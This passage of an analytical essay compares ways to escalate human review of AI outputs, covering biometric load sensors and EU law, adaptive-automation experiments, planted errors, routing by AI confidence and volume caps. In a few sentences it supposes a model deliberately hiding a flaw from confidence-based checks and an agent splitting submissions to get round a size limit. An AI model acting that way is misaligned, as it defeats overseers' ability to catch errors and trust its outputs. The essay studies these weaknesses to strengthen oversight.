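Even an accurate sensor might be illegal to use on employees. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble gives happiness, anger, embarrassment and satisfaction as examples of emotions. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and gives the example of systems that detect tiredness in pilots and drivers to prevent accidents.

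The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, also from February 2025, keep that exclusion, so a system that only detects a tired reviewer should be lawful under this rule. Cognitive load is harder to classify because it is listed as neither an emotion nor a physical state. It resembles fatigue in that how much someone is holding in mind is not a feeling. But under the guidelines, a school may not use emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention, and attention is close to what a load monitor is meant to detect.

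It is therefore unsettled whether the ban covers measuring cognitive load, and the answer may depend on the tool's design. The guidelines allow software that tracks where students look during an online exam, because it infers no emotion. A tool that records only which files a reviewer has read seems similar. A tool that interprets skin conductance as stress, as Cruz does, is much more likely to fall under the ban. A load score based on pupils and heartbeats is somewhere between the two.

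The safety exception would rarely help. The guidelines limit it to protecting life and health, and exclude general monitoring of stress at work. A hospital might be able to argue that it needs to monitor the people who check an AI's prescriptions, but an online shop could not use the exception to avoid applying a discount twice. Systems outside the ban may still count as high-risk if employers use them to monitor and evaluate workers.

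Heart and brain recordings can count as health data under the General Data Protection Regulation, and employers may process health data only on narrow grounds. One of these is explicit consent, but the European Data Protection Board considers consent from employees problematic in most cases because they may fear the consequences of refusing. The employer would also have to show that the monitoring was necessary, which is difficult if ordinary facts about a review predict its quality almost as well.

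This caution is justified partly because a wristband that estimates load could also reveal a heart condition, a pregnancy or a hangover. Beta blockers change the heartbeat and some medicines for attention disorders widen the pupils, so a system might repeatedly misjudge people because of their health. Staff who suspect that the readings will affect their appraisal may also become anxious, which would change the readings.

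A rating scale avoids most of these problems. Reviewers who rate their own effort provide no biometric data, so the ban on inferring emotions does not apply. But reviewers can choose a rating that helps them keep a difficult review or get rid of one.

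## Does escalating when load is high catch more flaws?

A sensor that misjudges many individual reviews could still be worth using if the reviews it flags contain more missed flaws than the rest, and if a second review then catches them. The best evidence for this comes from experiments in which a computer monitored people's bodily signals as they worked and gave them help when a signal crossed a threshold. People generally performed better with the help, but they were debugging programs, controlling simulated aircraft or answering quiz questions, not reviewing AI outputs.

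### Hints for students who were stuck

The most striking gains come from a debugging experiment with 120 computer science students. Golrang and Sharma (2026), in *RTMS*, gave each student 25 minutes to fix a medium-sized Python program with five planted bugs. The students wore eye-tracking glasses and a wristband that recorded their heartbeat. They were split into four groups of 30. The first group got no hints. The second got hints when a student's pupils suggested high cognitive load, the third when a student's heartbeat suggested stress, and the fourth when either did.

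The researchers set personal thresholds by having each student sit quietly for two or three minutes before starting. The system later offered help whenever a signal moved more than two standard deviations from that student's resting level. Students accepted every offer, and the editor then showed a short hint about the code they were looking at, such as to check where a loop starts and ends.

| Hints triggered by | Bugs fixed (of 5) | Time per fixed bug |
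|---|---|---|
| **Nothing (no hints)** | 0.90 | 284 seconds |
| **Stress** | 2.93 | 202 seconds |
| **Cognitive load** | 3.93 | 169 seconds |
| **Either** | 4.33 | 140 seconds |

The differences in bugs fixed are very large. Among students without hints, those who had scored higher on a Python test beforehand fixed more bugs, but this relationship was weak and not significant in the other groups. The times per fixed bug are less reliable. Stress-triggered hints are faster than load-triggered ones in the paper's text but slower in its table. At least three students without hints must also have fixed no bugs, and it is unclear what their time per fixed bug would be.

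No group got the same hints at random times, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the trigger from the effect of the hints. The hints would probably have helped a lot at any time, because the system drew them from a database of suggestions written for those particular bugs. An organisation could only have such a database for an AI-written code change if it already knew what was wrong with the change.

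Students in the group with both triggers got significantly more hints than students with only one trigger, which may be why they fixed the most bugs. Weaker students got more hints than stronger ones (a correlation of −0.63 between test score and number of hints), which may be why prior skill mattered less.

Students whose hints were triggered by load alone fixed one more bug on average than students whose hints were triggered by stress alone, although both groups got about the same number of hints. This suggests that timing matters. Heart measures respond more slowly than pupils, so some stress-triggered hints may have arrived after the student had moved on to other code. This is a reason to prefer a fast trigger to a slow one, but it doesn't show that either is better than a hint every three minutes.

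The thresholds may not have detected overload either. Sitting quietly is much less demanding than reading code, so a student could cross the threshold just by starting work. For reviewers, a baseline taken during ordinary reviews would make more sense.

### The same help at other times

Aviation researchers have studied this problem for decades as adaptive automation, in which a machine takes over part of a task, or hands it back, as the operator's state changes. They knew that frequent switching might help regardless of the operator's state. In one experiment, six pilots tracked a target better when the computer switched between manual and automatic control every 15 seconds than when it switched every 30 or 60 seconds.

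Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001), in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, therefore compared switching based on brain signals with switching at other times. Their 36 participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a cross while counting high-pitched tones. For 12 participants, the computer decided when to take over the joystick task by comparing an EEG engagement score with the person's own baseline. Another 12 got the same schedule of switches as a partner in the EEG group, regardless of their own brain activity. The remaining 12 got a similar number of switches at random times.

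| | Tracking error | Rated workload |
|---|---|---|
| **Switches based on the person's own EEG** | 8.55 | 63.7 |
| **Switches copied from a partner** | 11.06 | 88.0 |
| **Switches at random times** | 10.45 | 88.5 |

These averages include a session in which the computer followed the opposite rule and gave people the joystick task when their engagement was already high. The EEG group did best in the other session, when the computer took over at high engagement and handed the task back at low engagement. People given copied schedules showed no such benefit. The groups were small, and the overall difference in tracking error was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.049).

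In 2007, Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell reported a similar result for a more realistic task, controlling simulated drones. A neural network used operators' bodily signals to recognise periods of high workload, and the system then helped the operators. They performed better with this help than with no help or with help at random times. They improved more when the researchers set the criteria for giving help separately for each operator instead of using the group average.

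These two experiments are the strongest support for acting on a load signal, because they included the comparison that *RTMS* lacked. But their tasks were ones in which demand changes from moment to moment and a machine can relieve the operator at once. A machine can steer for ten seconds and give the joystick back with nothing lost, whereas someone interrupted while tracing a price through three files may have to start again.

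Air traffic control is closer to professional review, but the evidence there is weaker. Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, tested 12 students who were finishing a three-year controller course. Each handled two 15-minute traffic scenarios that began with five easy minutes and ended with five hard ones. In one scenario, the radar screen changed whenever the student's EEG workload score, averaged over 30 seconds, crossed a personal threshold. It hid less urgent alerts and aircraft that would not enter the student's sector, highlighted whichever aircraft was calling, and made collision warnings easier to notice.

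The researchers set the thresholds using two three-minute practice runs, one easy and one hard. The software distinguished the two with 75% accuracy. The help came on more often in the hard period, as intended. Students responded faster with the system on (*p* = 0.045), and their EEG workload score in the hard period was lower. They also rated their workload lower, but this difference was not significant (*p* = 0.068).

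Aricò and colleagues did not give the help at random times or leave it on throughout. The traffic always became heavy in the last five minutes, so a timer might have switched the help on just as well as the EEG did. They also measured how quickly students dealt with aircraft, which is different from noticing a problem.

*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by offering people help from a language model. Thirty-two participants answered general-knowledge questions while software estimated their load from skin conductance and mouse movements. When the estimate crossed a threshold, the software offered to explain any part of the question. It adjusted the threshold after each question. For example, if someone had answered incorrectly without being offered help, it lowered the threshold so that help would come sooner. Each participant also did a block of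 questions in which the software made the opposite adjustments and another in which it made random ones.

| Adjustment of the threshold | Correct answers | Offers of help (in 20 questions) | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Matched to the person's needs** | 62% | 14.0 | 9.8 |
| **Random** | 55% | 11.2 | 6.8 |
| **Opposite** | 51% | 11.5 | 6.0 |

People had answered 41% of questions correctly in an initial block without help. But this experiment provides little evidence about whether the sensor was useful, because all three conditions used the same bodily signals and differed only in how the software moved the threshold. Moving the threshold required knowing whether each answer was correct, which nobody knows at the end of a review. The load estimate also took into account whether a question was hard for most people.

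People could again have done better because they got more help. With matched adjustments, they accepted about three more explanations and got about 1.4 more questions right than with random adjustments. If each accepted explanation raised the chance of a correct answer by about 50 percentage points, the extra explanations would account for the whole difference.

Research on reviewers of AI outputs is at an earlier stage. Garousi suggests measuring strain by review time and the number of discarded AI suggestions, but leaves trying these measures to future studies.

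### What an organisation would gain in 1,000 reviews

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 outputs contain one flaw each. Reviewers are overloaded when they check 200 of the outputs, and flaws are as common in those as in the other 800. Reviewers miss 60% of flaws when overloaded and 30% otherwise. They therefore miss six of the 10 flaws in the first group and 12 of the 40 in the second, for a total of 18.

A sensor flags 80% of the overloaded reviews and 20% of the others, which is 160 of each per 1,000 reviews. These 320 reviews contain 7.2 of the missed flaws on average, 1.4 more than the roughly 5.8 in 320 reviews picked at random. The remaining 10.8 missed flaws are in reviews the sensor did not flag.

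In general,

extra misses captured = *F* × *o*(1 − *o*) × (*s* − *f*) × (*m*₁ − *m*₀).

Here *F* is the number of flaws and *o* is the share of reviews in which the reviewer is overloaded. The sensor flags a share *s* of those reviews and a share *f* of the others. Reviewers miss a share *m*₁ of flaws when they are overloaded and *m*₀ when they are not. In the example, the formula gives 50 × 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 1.44.

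A perfect sensor (*s* = 1 and *f* = 0) would flag only 2.4 more missed flaws than chance. It would flag 200 reviews containing six missed flaws, and the other 12 would get through because the reviewers who missed them weren't overloaded.

The assumed rates of 80% and 20% are also optimistic for a sensor in an office. *Beyond Productivity* (2026) found that the load developers felt during real software work was more strongly associated with their use of generative AI and their work context than with signals from wearable devices. If a sensor flagged 60% of overloaded reviews and 40% of the others, it would escalate 440 reviews, which would contain about half a missed flaw more than 440 reviews chosen at random.

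The last factor in the formula, *m*₁ − *m*₀, may be negative, because the evidence is mixed on whether reviewers miss more flaws under high or low load. If overloaded reviewers miss 30% of flaws and the others miss 60%, the total number of missed flaws rises to 27, and the sensor still captures 7.2 of them. Choosing 320 reviews at random would capture 8.6, so the organisation would do better to ignore the sensor. It would do better still to choose 320 reviews that the sensor had not flagged, which would capture 9.3.

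So far, the flaws have been equally common in every kind of review. In practice, AI systems may make more mistakes in complicated outputs, which are also the ones most likely to overload a reviewer. If 20 of the 50 flaws are in the 200 overloaded reviews, the sensor looks much better:

| | Missed in total | In the 320 flagged reviews | In 320 picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flaws spread evenly, overloaded reviewers miss more** | 18 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
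| **Flaws spread evenly, overloaded reviewers miss fewer** | 27 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| **Flaws concentrated, overloaded reviewers miss more** | 21 | 11.4 | 6.7 |
| **Flaws concentrated, overloaded reviewers miss fewer** | 24 | 8.4 | 7.7 |

If flaws are concentrated in complicated outputs, escalating when the sensor detects high load catches more flaws than escalating at random. This holds even if overloaded reviewers are more careful, because the outputs they review contain so many more flaws. This is the best theoretical argument for escalating on load. But the sensor would then mainly be detecting complicated outputs, and an organisation could probably measure their complexity more cheaply than the reviewer's pulse.

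### What the flag should trigger

Flagging a review that contains a missed flaw doesn't help until someone finds the flaw. The obvious response is to send the review to a second person, but how much that helps depends on why the first reviewer was overloaded.

If the first reviewer was tired or distracted, a fresh colleague would miss only 30% of flaws. If the output itself is overwhelming, the colleague will be overloaded too and miss 60%. In the original example, with evenly spread flaws, the second reviewer would catch:

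| | Missed flaws in the 320 | Caught if the second reviewer is fresh | Caught if the same outputs overload both reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged by the sensor** | 7.2 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| **Picked at random** | 5.8 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

When the output itself causes the high load, the sensor loses almost all of its advantage, because it flags the reviews where a second person is least likely to find the flaw. Organisations should send these outputs to someone who knows that part of the system well, rather than to whoever is free. Even then, a colleague who lacks the same crucial fact as the first reviewer will miss the same flaw, regardless of either person's load.

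A break takes less effort than escalating and needs no second person. It could help if strain has built up over a long session, but it does not make the output any simpler. Someone who could not follow the double discount through three files before lunch still has to compare the same files afterwards. The timing of the break also matters. Liu and colleagues describe interviews in which developers found the same suggestion helpful at a natural pause but disruptive in the middle of coding. A review tool could wait until the reviewer finishes a file before suggesting a break.

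Giving the reviewer a smaller piece makes the task itself easier, as long as the parts that conflict stay together. The radar screen in the air traffic experiment could safely hide aircraft because the computer could identify which ones would not enter the sector. But nobody knows in advance which of 40 files are unrelated to a flaw. It would be safer to keep every file available and show related passages together on the screen.

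An AI checker does not get tired, and the organisation could run it on every output, so it is less obvious why a load sensor should decide when to use it. Suppose the checker finds 60% of the flaws that human reviewers miss. It would find 4.3 of these flaws if run on the 320 flagged reviews, and 10.8 if run on all 1,000. The main reason not to run it on every output would be false alarms, each of which people would have to look into. If the checker wrongly objects to 10% of sound outputs, it would raise about 30 false alarms over the flagged reviews and 95 over all 1,000. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that an AI's verification of another AI's output must itself be verified when a person is accountable for the result.

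The organisation also has to decide whether reviewers can refuse help. Letting reviewers ask for help themselves would avoid the need for sensors, but people seldom ask. Liu and colleagues cite research in which often fewer than 10% of survey respondents used optional explanations. Offering help at the right moment only partly solves this. In their own experiment, 27 of the 32 participants said that whether they accepted help depended on their confidence in their answer. Reviewers who miss flaws are often confident, so many would decline a second look when they needed it.

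None of these responses suits a reviewer who misses flaws because the work demands too little. Aviation researchers have built systems for that problem too. In Prinzel and colleagues' experiment, the computer handed the joystick task back to the participant when engagement fell. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019) describes a system with the same aim for controllers who lose track of what highly automated equipment is doing. A review tool could respond to low load by asking for something that takes thought, such as a written prediction of what the code will charge for ten items. But it would also ask this of experts who find the review easy and have already checked the code properly.

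### Delay, false alarms and the second reviewer's queue

If a second review takes 20 minutes, 320 of them take about 107 hours. A fresh second reviewer would catch five flaws in that time, or one every 21 hours. Picking the reviews at random would raise that to about 26 hours. Whether either is worthwhile depends on the harm a flaw does. Catching a misplaced discount may not justify 21 hours of an engineer's time, but catching a dangerous prescription would.

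Half of the sensor's flags in this example are false alarms, raised when the reviewer was not overloaded. Afergan's (2014) system adjusted a drone path-planning simulator to the operator's workload. To limit the harm from such errors, it acted only when confidence in its workload estimate was high, and it changed only parts of the display that the operator had no reason to monitor.

The first precaution would help a little in review. With a stricter threshold, the same sensor might flag half of the overloaded reviews and only 5% of the others. That would escalate 140 reviews, with one missed flaw per 39 reviews, compared with one per 44 at the looser threshold and one per 56 when picking at random. But the escalated reviews would contain only 3.6 missed flaws, instead of 7.2 at the looser threshold. The second precaution is a reason to run an AI check in the background, which would not disturb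 the reviewer unless it found something.

Second reviewers can also fall behind. Suppose a team does 100 reviews a week, and the sensor sends 32 of them to a colleague who has time for 36. In the simplest queueing model, where arrivals and review times vary at random, the average time from escalation to decision is

*W* = 1/(*μ* − *λ*),

where *μ* is the number of reviews the colleague can do in a week and *λ* is the number that arrive. An escalated review then takes a quarter of a week on average. If two more arrive each week, it takes half a week, and if the number reaches 36, the backlog keeps growing. A busy spell that overloads the first reviewers would raise the number of flags just when their colleague had the least time to spare.

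The colleague would also get a more demanding mix of work than anyone else on the team. If the organisation monitored that person's load too, the sensor would flag many of the escalated reviews again, so the rule needs a point where someone makes a final decision. Under time pressure, that decision could easily become another quick approval.

*Flow-by-Flow* proposes limiting the work before it reaches any reviewer. It would estimate the demand each submission places on reviewers from features a computer can count, and cap the total demand admitted to review in each period. This protects both first and second reviewers and needs no sensors. The drawback is that outputs above the cap have to wait, including sound ones, because the method deliberately does not check whether an output is correct.

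Escalation could also make first reviewers less careful, because someone who knows that a sensor will send difficult cases to a colleague has less reason to work hard on them. If this made first reviewers miss an extra 10% of all flaws, they would let through five more per 1,000 reviews, which would cancel most of the benefit of even a fresh second reviewer.

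## Escalating on behaviour, planted errors or AI confidence instead

An organisation could escalate reviews based on signals that are more directly related to missed flaws than cognitive load is, and that don't require wearable sensors. Review software can record that someone approved a long change in a minute, managers can plant flaws and score reviewers on whether they catch them, and an AI checker can flag outputs to which it assigns low confidence.

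### What the reviewer did

If the log for the shop's code change shows that the reviewer never opened the invoice file, they cannot have seen the double discount, whatever their cognitive load. The same applies to a report whose reviewer never opened the cited accounts, or a function that nobody tested on an order of ten.

Speed is the simplest trigger for escalation. Someone who approves a 400-line change in 90 seconds has spent less than a quarter of a second on each line. That may be enough if an agent renamed one variable throughout, but not if it rewrote the pricing rules, so the threshold has to depend on the kind of change. *Flow-by-Flow* cites some evidence that time matters, from research on patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. Promotion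 may change an examiner's habits in other ways, but this is still better evidence than a correlation among reviewers who chose their own pace.

In the prescribing logs, students did not open the page on the dangerous medicine in 127 of the 240 cases without alerts. A rule that escalated those 127 cases for skipped references would have caught 73 of the 113 misses, compared with about 60 if the same number of cases had been picked at random. This modest gain depends on knowing which page mattered. A hospital would not know that, so it would have to escalate every case in which someone left any page unopened, which would be most cases.

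### Looking at a flaw without reporting it

Radiologists have tried a subtler behavioural trigger, gaze time. Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel (1993), in *Perceptual enhancement of tumor targets in chest X-ray images*, report that readers look directly and at length at about 65% of the lung tumours they miss. On average, they looked at the area of a missed tumour for 2.44 seconds, compared with 2.76 seconds for a tumour they reported and 0.51 seconds for a healthy area.

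In 1990, the same three researchers used this pattern to tell radiologists where to look again. A computer tracked each reader's eyes during a first search, then circled every area where their gaze had rested for more than a second. A score based on both hits and false alarms rose by 16% in absolute terms. Compared with a second look without circles, readers reported 20% more of the tumours and made 27% fewer false reports. If the circles had just made readers more suspicious, false reports would have increased, so the circles seem to have improved sensitivity.

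The gaze data may not have been essential. When the researchers repeated the experiment and simply circled places likely to contain tumours, performance rose by 21%. A hospital would still need a way to choose those places, such as gaze. The circle itself also seems to help. In the 1993 experiments, five trainee radiologists looked for very faint tumours and were scored on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.50 when searching freely, 0.61 when told beforehand where to look, and 0.77 when a circle on the X-ray also marked the place. But people were worse at detecting tumours outside the circle than inside it, so a tool that highlights one suspicious passage could draw attention away from a flaw in the next.

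Later results were weaker. Donovan, Manning and Crawford tested 40 people, from novices to experienced radiologists, in *Performance changes in lung nodule detection following perceptual feedback of eye movements*. Half saw a record of their own gaze before looking again, and half just looked again. Those who saw the record improved by 3.3% on average. Most of that gain came from first-level radiography students, who improved by 8.4%, and experienced readers did not benefit. Similar students who only took a second look improved by 5.3%, which was not statistically significant. With five people in each subgroup, the experiment cannot show that the gaze record was better than a second look.

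Showing people where they have not looked seems to help even less. Drew and Williams (2017), in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, ran six experiments in which 109 people searched for a faint shape, usually in an outdoor photograph. Some could press a key to see which areas they had neglected. Others saw their ten least-viewed areas after answering and could change their answer. Only one experiment found a benefit, which disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with more targets. In that experiment, the neglected areas contained the shape in only about 8% of the trials where a shape was present, so most misses must have had another cause.

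This result may not apply to unopened files. People can notice part of a photograph without looking straight at it, but they can't see any of a file they haven't opened. The radiology findings are more relevant to a reviewer who keeps returning to the invoice file's discount line and then approves the change. A tool could prompt that reviewer for their conclusion about the line.

Other systems compare a radiologist's finished reading with the image. *Beyond the First Read* (2025) describes RADAR, an AI that suggests areas the radiologist may have missed. On simulated errors, it found 78% of the missed abnormalities, and 44% of its suggestions were correct. That works out to about 99 false suggestions for every 100 missed abnormalities. *Enhancing Radiological Diagnosis* (2024) describes CoRaX, which adds the radiologist's gaze to the comparison. The researchers again used planted errors,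 which they acknowledge did not cover the full range of real ones.

Behavioural triggers share a weakness, which is that a reviewer can be active without understanding the work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, most people who missed a silent defect had done more than the required check, so a rule that flags missing tests would not have caught them. People can also fake the activity that a log records. If staff know that an unopened file triggers a second review, they will click on every file, and a short script could do it for them. The log then shows complete coverage for careful and careless reviewers alike. Logs are most informative when nobody has a reason to fake them, which is a reason not to use them in appraisals.

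### Planting known errors

An organisation can plant errors by putting outputs with known flaws into the ordinary queue and recording whether reviewers object. It must withdraw each flawed output before anyone acts on it. Planting errors measures the share of flaws reviewers catch, which is what the organisation cares about, and does not depend on any theory of why they miss the rest.

Airports have the longest experience with this method. In threat image projection, software occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the baggage X-rays that security officers (screeners) inspect. The US Transportation Security Administration used it to assess individual officers and plan their training, according to TSA's *Threat Image Projection*. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) explains that airports typically add these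 images to 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the threat was planted. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose score falls below a threshold, and some airports attach rewards or penalties to the scores.

Planting errors may also improve detection, since people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. By the earlier formula for the best criterion, Ana would catch about 1% of the flaws if 1% of outputs were flawed, and 12% if planting raised the share to 5%. A reviewer who already treats a miss as much worse than a false alarm would gain less.

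Scores from a small number of planted errors are imprecise. Suppose a reviewer catches 14 of 20, or 70%. A standard 95% interval for the true catch rate is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²]) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of planted errors and *z* is 1.96. The interval runs from about 48% to 85%, so this reviewer could be missing half of the flaws or only one in seven. With 70 catches out of 100, the interval narrows to between 60% and 78%.

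Buser and colleagues tested how many planted images an airport needs, using about 1.2 million responses from 728 screeners over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in ability. Reliability reached 0.7 after about 100 images per person, provided that screeners caught fewer than 90% on average. It rose with the number of images as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts:

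new reliability = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*],

where *r* is the original reliability and *k* is how many times longer the new test is. By this formula, 20 images would give a reliability of only about 0.32. Psychologists recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. Those levels would take about 170 and 390 images.

The screeners saw about 1,650 planted images each, so a typical screener would reach 100 in about three months. Someone who reviews 50 AI outputs a week would need about a year to see that many planted errors, even if one output in 25 contained one. Planted errors can therefore show that a person needs training or a regular second reviewer, but not whether they have just missed a flaw.

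Missing a single planted error is still weak evidence that a reviewer is inattentive in the current session. Suppose a reviewer is inattentive in one session out of five, and misses 70% of planted errors in those sessions and 30% in the others. After one miss, the chance that the current session is an inattentive one rises from 20% to about 37%. Rechecking the session's other approvals might be sensible if mistakes could do serious harm, but most of the sessions rechecked would be attentive ones.

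Pooling results across a team gives answers sooner. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation security research centre, describes a study that used planted images to measure screeners' detection over their shifts. When workload was high, detection began to fall after ten minutes and then fell faster. A software company could likewise compare how well its reviewers as a group catch planted errors in their first and fourth hours, without judging any individual.

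### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

A high score on planted flaws is reassuring only if they are about as hard to find as real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from one European airport. The screeners judged that 34% of such images looked artificial or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of threats added to loose items in a tray but only 8% of those added to bags. Screeners at that airport caught 88% of planted threats, but they may have caught some of them by recognising that the images were fake.

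Even so, screeners who scored better on planted images were more likely to catch real prohibited items. Buser and colleagues found this by comparing the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle such items through security.

Organisations that review AI outputs would have to establish this link for themselves. A double discount that spans three files and still looks like the agent's own work is harder to plant than a flipped sign in a line of code. An organisation could reuse real flaws that it discovered after approval, but the hardest flaws would be missing because nobody has found them. It would also need to include outputs it knows to be sound to count false alarms, which the usual airport system does not measure.

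### Sending people what the AI doubts

Organisations can also choose which outputs to escalate by looking at the outputs themselves. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model. An AI rater searched the web, collected quotations and judged whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict.

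In a study by Jain and colleagues, the AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Individual people working without it were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among them was right 80.6% of the time. The researchers kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the human vote otherwise. The human vote decided 280 sentences and was right on 71.3% of them, while the AI was right on 60.5%. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

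They also tested nine ways of using the AI to help people with these doubtful sentences. Only one significantly improved accuracy. Showing people the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, without its reasoning or verdict, raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%.

The advantage of showing evidence came from the cases where the AI was wrong. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when it was right, compared with 71% for people without help. But they did significantly worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong, and on these sentences it was wrong about 40% of the time. People who saw only the evidence were right 79% of the time when the AI was right, and did no worse than unaided people when it was wrong. A quotation can be useful even if the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Showing arguments for both verdicts did not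 mislead people either, but it did not help them, perhaps because they skipped the long text.

In a further run, a majority vote of people who saw the evidence brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of this, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. Once raters had more experience, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone. An organisation using such a system would therefore have to keep testing whether the assistance still improved accuracy.

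### The follow-up across more tasks

The gain almost disappeared on a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,886 items from nine sources, covering expert knowledge, factual questions, long documents and the detection of deception. They compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model much weaker than today's best, with people recruited online. On the 952 items used to test routing, the model was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of people was right 49.9% of the time. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, about four more correct items than the model alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

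Part of the problem was that people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even perfect routing would have added only about nine percentage points to the model's accuracy. Items on which the model had low confidence were also hard for people. On the 122 test items chosen for low confidence, unaided people were right 28.4% of the time and the model 37.7%, so giving all 122 to people would have reduced accuracy.

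The model's confidence was also a poor guide to which items people could help with. On the deception tasks, it separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. Yet in one set of conversations from those tasks, people were slightly more accurate than the model and better at noticing social manipulation, while the model was better at noticing technical threats.

Xu and colleagues tried two kinds of help on the low-confidence items. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy to 38.3%, mostly because they accepted correct suggestions. When the model's answer was wrong, the improvement was small and not significant. Splitting the items into smaller questions helped with some factual tasks but failed completely on deception, because the model's questions covered the topic of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and not whether the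 AI in it was behaving suspiciously.

### When the model is confidently wrong

These results support the main objection to routing by confidence, which is that an AI may be confident on the items where its mistakes matter most. Even in Jain and colleagues' experiment, where confidence was a fairly good guide, the AI made about 125 of its 236 errors, going by their figures, on sentences that no person would have checked.

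Running a model many times exposes only mistakes that vary from run to run. If an AI checker always assumes that the shop's checkout file passes the full price, all 50 runs will approve the double discount, and its confidence will be 100%. A model deliberately hiding a flaw would have no reason to express doubt about it.

Random audits would reveal the size of the problem without solving it. Auditing 5% of the AI's confident verdicts in the DeepMind experiment would have uncovered about six of the 125 errors, if the auditors missed nothing. An organisation can also take possible harm into account. A change to payment code with a 2% chance of a flaw that would waste 50 hours has an expected loss of one hour. A change to a help page with a 20% chance of a flaw that would waste one hour has an expected loss of 12 minutes. The payment change deserves attention first, even though the AI is much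 surer of it.

### Limiting the volume of review

Limiting volume doesn't require anyone to judge whether an output is correct or a reviewer is struggling. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU already has such a limit for airport screeners, who may inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although researchers know little about how performance changes over a session.

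*Flow-by-Flow* (August 2026) applies the idea to institutions such as patent offices and journals, where anyone can use AI to produce more submissions. Careful review is possible only if

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*,

where *V* is the number of submissions, *L* is the time each one needs and *C* is the time reviewers have. If the left side grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. The paper therefore recommends limiting how many submissions each verified person can make, in addition to its cap on total review time.

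It estimates *L* by dividing each countable feature by its median for past submissions, counting any ratio below 1 as 1, and multiplying the ratios. A code change with twice the median number of lines, files and function calls would score 8. One with ten times the median number of lines but few files or calls would score 10. The score is a guess at the work involved, and nobody has validated it against actual review times. But the cap applies to the hours reviewers actually spend, such as 100 a week for a whole office. If the score is too low, reviewers get through fewer submissions that week but don't have to rush.

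The paper suggests plotting errors against workload and setting the cap below the point where errors begin to rise, then occasionally planting errors to check that detection has not slipped. In its simulation, combining submission limits with the score delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding review capacity alone. That figure depends on assumed growth rates, and the advantage usually disappeared if submitters learned to evade the score within about six years. They might do so much sooner, since AI can easily rewrite a document to fit a page limit.

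A company that runs its own agents has more control, because it can tell them to submit less. But if an agent got round a size limit by submitting the shop's three files separately, the limit could hide delocalised flaws, just as dividing a review among several people can.

### Comparing the triggers

| Trigger | What it detects | How fast | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Load sensor** | Strain, whatever its cause | Seconds to minutes | Reviewers who miss flaws without strain; stress, light or illness |
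| **Effort rating** | How hard reviewers think they worked | After the review | Comparisons they never made; ratings chosen to suit them |
| **Fast approval or skipped files, sources and tests** | Checks that did not happen | At approval | Opening without reading; irrelevant tests |
| **Long gaze without an objection** | Places that held attention but led to no report | During the review or just after | Flaws nobody dwelt on |
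| **Planted errors** | People or teams who catch few known flaws | Weeks to months | Plants that are too easy or look fake |
| **AI confidence** | Outputs the AI finds doubtful | Before human review | Confident mistakes and deception |
| **Volume limit** | More work than reviewers have time for | Before human review | Denser or split outputs |

One way to compare triggers is by how concentrated errors are in the items they flag. In the DeepMind experiment, the 15% of sentences with the lowest confidence contained 47% of the AI's errors, about 3.2 times as many as a random 15% would. In the prescribing experiment, the rule about unopened pages would have captured about 1.2 times as many misses as random selection, about the same ratio as the load sensor in the invented example of 1,000 reviews. The comparison is rough because the first figure counts the AI's errors and the other two count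 what people missed. On Xu and colleagues' deception tasks, the ratio for AI confidence would be about one, the same as random selection.

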